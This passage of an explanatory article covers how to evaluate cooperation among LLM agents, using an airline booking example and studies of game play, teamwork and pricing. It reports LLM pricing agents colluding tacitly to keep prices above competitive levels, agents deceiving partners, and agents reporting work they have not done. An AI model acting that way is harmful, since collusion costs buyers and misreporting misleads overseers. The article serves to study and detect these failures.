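| **Understanding itself and others** | Predicting others' choices, judging whom to trust, knowing its own abilities | Does it notice when a partner stops releasing seats? |
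| **Communication and commitment** | Keeping promises, protecting private information, deception, threats | Does it release the seats it promised after late fares have risen? |
| **Norms** | Following norms, punishing those who break them, proposing new institutions | Does it refuse a known refuser but help an airline that refused for good reason? |
| **Strategy** | Consistency, finding Pareto improvements, resisting exploitation | Does it suggest a swap when both airlines would gain? |

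Not all of these properties are desirable, and whether one is useful depends on the agent's other properties and the setting in which the agent works. For some properties, such as deception, an evaluator should test the agent's ability and its tendency separately. A booking agent might be able to lie about its costs but rarely do so.

Tilli acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that the properties overlap. For example, an agent may keep its promises only because it expects that breaking one would damage its reputation. Tilli also acknowledges that an agent may behave differently in different groups of agents. Current models' tendencies come largely from training to be helpful and harmless, so they may not indicate how agents trained for other purposes will behave.

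The most serious limit of Tilli's approach is that researchers may leave out an important property or define it badly, which could make earlier results useless. She therefore still sees a role for simulations, because researchers could use an agent's properties to predict what will happen in a simulated market, then run the simulation to check. Her approach is still a proposal and will need many such checks before an owner can rely on a list of scores.

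### Evidence that games predict teamwork

Games might still be useful if they predict how well agents do real work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested this with 41 open-weight models of 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model played six games, usually as two groups of five players, and its average behaviour in them formed its "cooperative profile".

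The O-ring game, named after the small part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, illustrates the tension between contributing to a team and using up a shared resource. Ten players in two teams draw on a pool of 200 units. Each player withdraws up to 10 units, which reduces its own earnings. A team's output is the product of its members' withdrawals, so it falls to zero if any member withdraws nothing. Output also falls as the pool shrinks. If both teams produce enough, every player earns 20 minus its own withdrawal. Both teams just succeed when everyone withdraws 6, and each player earns 14. They also succeed when everyone withdraws 10, but each player earns only 10.

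The same models then worked as scientific teams. Four teams of two or three agents took turns to prepare a dataset, build a model, evaluate it and write a report, all sharing one budget. Another language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The researchers compared these scores with the models' results in the games across 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, adjusting for model size and scores on standard ability tests.

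The table shows the average change in a report's score when a measure of a model's behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher, which is a typical difference between models.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withdraws more in the O-ring game** | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| **Makes more effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward** | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
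| **Takes more from a common pool** | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| **Takes more from a common pool when players can punish each other** | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| **Gives more to its group's fund** | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| **Gives more to avoid a shared loss** | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

The O-ring game gave the most consistent result: models that withdrew more wrote worse reports on all three measures. The difference was about 2 percentage points for accuracy and 23 for completeness. In the other games, a given behaviour went with better scores on one measure and worse on another. Models that gave more to their group's fund wrote less accurate and less complete reports, so no single score for cooperativeness would have predicted the results.

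The two largest numbers, +0.651 and −0.520, need particular caution. Models that take a lot from a common pool probably also do so when others can punish them, which makes it hard to separate the effects. When the researchers measured the models' behaviour in a separate first step, the numbers shrank to +0.418 and −0.261. The study also compares only 41 models, however many reports each one wrote, so the uncertainty in its estimates is probably greater than the published ranges show.

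Kumar and colleagues do not claim that cooperative play causes good teamwork, only that the two are associated. In one of their tests, asking agents to think about what the others believed and intended made them play games more cooperatively. In the scientific teams, the same request made the reports slightly more complete but did not improve their accuracy or quality. An owner who adjusts an agent until it scores well in games may therefore see little improvement in its work.

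The study shows that some games help predict later teamwork, which partly answers Tilli's criticism. But the agents in each scientific team were copies of one model with a common goal, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for rival airlines. Games are best used for choosing which models to test further. One round of all six games took about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific project. About 20 rounds gave a reliable profile, so an owner could get one in about the time three projects take.

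### When cooperation harms outsiders

A system can do well in all these tests and still do harm, because the tests measure only the agents that take part. In the airline example that Doran and colleagues report, the tests would not count Euro Jet's loss when the other two airlines start selling journeys from Paris to Edinburgh, or the gain to passengers who get a new choice of flights.

Compare the new route with an agreement among all three airlines to raise their fares. The table gives the change in each party's position.

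| | New connecting route | Agreement on higher fares |
|---|---|---|
| **Air International** | +1 | +1 |
| **GB Airlines** | +1 | +1 |
| **Euro Jet** | −1.5 | +1 |
| **Passengers** | +2 | −4 |
| **Total** | +2.5 | −1 |

A test that records only the payoffs of Air International and GB Airlines gives both arrangements the same score. If it also includes Euro Jet, the fare agreement looks better because all three airlines gain. The difference that both tests miss is the effect on passengers, which the evaluator also has to measure.

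The total also helps distinguish ordinary competition from collusion. The new route creates enough value to compensate Euro Jet in full and still leave everyone else better off, whereas passengers lose more from the higher fares than the airlines gain. Competition always harms some rivals, so an evaluator who objected to every loss outside the group would have to reject most partnerships that are useful.

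Besides miscoordination and conflict, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists collusion as a third kind of failure, in which cooperation succeeds but should not have happened. The report also names seven risk factors that can lead to such failures. For the airlines, they might take these forms:

- **Information asymmetries:** one agent hides a better offer from the other.
- **Network effects:** a fault in one agent spreads to every airline that trades with it.
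- **Selection pressures:** owners keep the agents that earn most, including those that exploit others.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents respond to each other's fare changes so fast that prices swing wildly.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents cannot make believable promises, or they use believable threats.
- **Emergent agency:** the agents together behave as if they had a goal that none of their owners gave them.
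- **Multi-agent security:** an attacker who controls one agent uses it to reach the others.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers can collude without talking to each other. If they compete repeatedly, the threat of punishment can keep prices high, just as it can keep the booking agents helping each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for high prices set by algorithms that nobody designed to collude.

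*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises the earlier evidence. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and others, simple learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, to punish a seller that cut its price, and then to return to the high price. Assad and others found that where two petrol stations in Germany competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

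Researchers disagree about how general this is. Some attribute the high prices in experiments to programs that had not tried enough alternatives. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning methods with two sellers of identical products. Excluding one method that often kept prices high, 20 of the 21 pairings ended at competitive prices, though some took millions of rounds.

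LLM agents can reach high prices much faster. Lee reports that the agents in an early test, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), did so within a few dozen rounds after a short instruction to maximise profit. Lee's own experiment used the cheapest models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. Four sellers set prices at the same time for 200 rounds and could not communicate.

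The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that gave the sellers the highest joint profit was 2.05. Raising the price from 1.33 to 2.05 would increase the sellers' combined profit by 0.48 per round and cost buyers 0.66. The table shows where each market ended up. Its last two columns show how well sellers and buyers did as percentages. Sellers are at 0 percent when they earn the competitive profit and 100 percent when they earn the highest joint profit. Buyers are at 100 percent when they do as well as under competition and 0 percent when they do only as well as they would at a price of 2.05.

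| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' gain (%) | Buyers' benefit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 1.91 | 79 | 21 |
| **Four Gemini** | 2.29 | 72 | −19 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 1.51 | 24 | 76 |
| **Four GPT** | 2.62 | −15 | −11 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 2.08 | 92 | −1 |
| **One of each** | 1.41 | 2 | 94 |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that many buyers bought nothing. This left buyers worse off than a cartel would have, and the sellers earned less than competitive sellers would have. An evaluator who looked only at profits might conclude that the sellers were competing, so evaluators have to measure the effect on buyers directly.

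The seller that raises prices may gain the least. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept prices high, at an average of 1.85, while DeepSeek charged 1.79. DeepSeek took more customers and captured 87 percent of the possible gain, while Gemini captured 59 percent. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would therefore find one that had only followed Gemini's high prices.

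### What makes price collusion more or less likely

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers' circumstances, mainly using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price rise (%) |
|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22 |
| **One patient agent and one that maximises immediate profit** | 10 |
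| **Two patient agents, only one with good data on rivals' past prices** | 7 |
| **A larger and a smaller model, both patient** | 21 |
| **Three patient agents** | 36 |
| **Four patient agents** | 11 |
| **Five patient agents** | 3 |

Collusion weakened when the sellers differed in patience or information, but not when they differed only in model size, in which case the larger model led and the smaller one followed. More sellers helped buyers only once there were at least four. Even four sellers don't reliably protect buyers, since the four Claude sellers in Lee's experiment charged 44 percent more than the competitive price.

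The way a company connects a model to its pricing system also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set one price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally chose a set of possible prices and the probability of charging each. An auditor who examines only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

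Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* found that outside enforcement reduced collusion between language models, while a ban in the prompt did not. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini did respond to such instructions. An evaluator should therefore compare prices with and without the instruction.

The same platform rules can support both useful cooperation and collusion. Records of past behaviour let airlines reward partners that release seats, but also punish partners that cut fares. A contract can fine an airline for withholding seats or for charging too little. The platform can reduce the risk of collusion by sharing records of released seats while keeping sales data private, and by accepting contracts about seats but not about fares. It can't hide fares, because passengers need to see them.

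### Recording what a mechanism does

Tewolde argues that researchers testing cooperation mechanisms should check who benefits and who bears the burdens, because more cooperation isn't always safer. The proposed mechanism card would list these findings next to the mechanism's requirements and guarantees. Tewolde also wants researchers to test whether stronger agents can use a mechanism to exploit weaker ones, and whether it still works when some agents are deceptive.

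Under the airlines' contract, an agent that refuses to help pays 1.5 to one that helps. A card for this contract might contain the following entries.

| Part of the card | Entry for the airlines' contract |
|---|---|
| **Requirements** | Both agents sign before acting. A payment service can tell who refused and collect the money. |
| **Model and guarantee** | Helping costs 1 and brings the other airline 2. Helping is each agent's best choice if the service can prove more than two-thirds of refusals. |
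| **Version tested** | The models, prompts and contract wording, the number of airlines, and what each agent could see. |
| **Performance** | Each airline's share of the possible gain, and the results for the worst-off airline. |
| **Safety failures** | Any contracts about fares, false reports of refusal, or losses to passengers. |

The two-thirds figure comes from dividing the 1 that a refuser saves by the payment of 1.5. If tests show that the service proves only half of all refusals, anyone reading the card can see that the guarantee no longer holds.

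A card describes one version in one setting, so the platform would have to update it whenever owners switch to new models or the rules change. Someone other than the participating airlines would also need to fill in the section on safety failures, since the airlines have little reason to report harm to their customers.

### A checklist for evaluators

An evaluator can use the following measurements before a system goes into use and repeat them afterwards.

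| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| **Each owner's payoff, with and without the exchange** | The average rises, but one owner earns less than its fallback. |
| **Results with requests automated, then with replies automated** | The agent does well only when others' replies are guaranteed. |
| **Behaviour under different wording and in realistic tasks** | The agent helps in a familiar game but not in the work it will do. |
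| **Promises compared with actions** | The agent reports work that it has not done. |
| **Results with a selfish or deceptive partner** | The agent keeps helping a partner that gives nothing back. |
| **Results at the planned size, with other companies' models** | Adding agents produces little extra output. |
| **Prices, sales and benefits to customers** | Prices rise without a rise in costs, or stay high after a rival cuts its own. |
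| **Effects on rivals and others outside the group** | The participants' gains are smaller than the losses of everyone else. |
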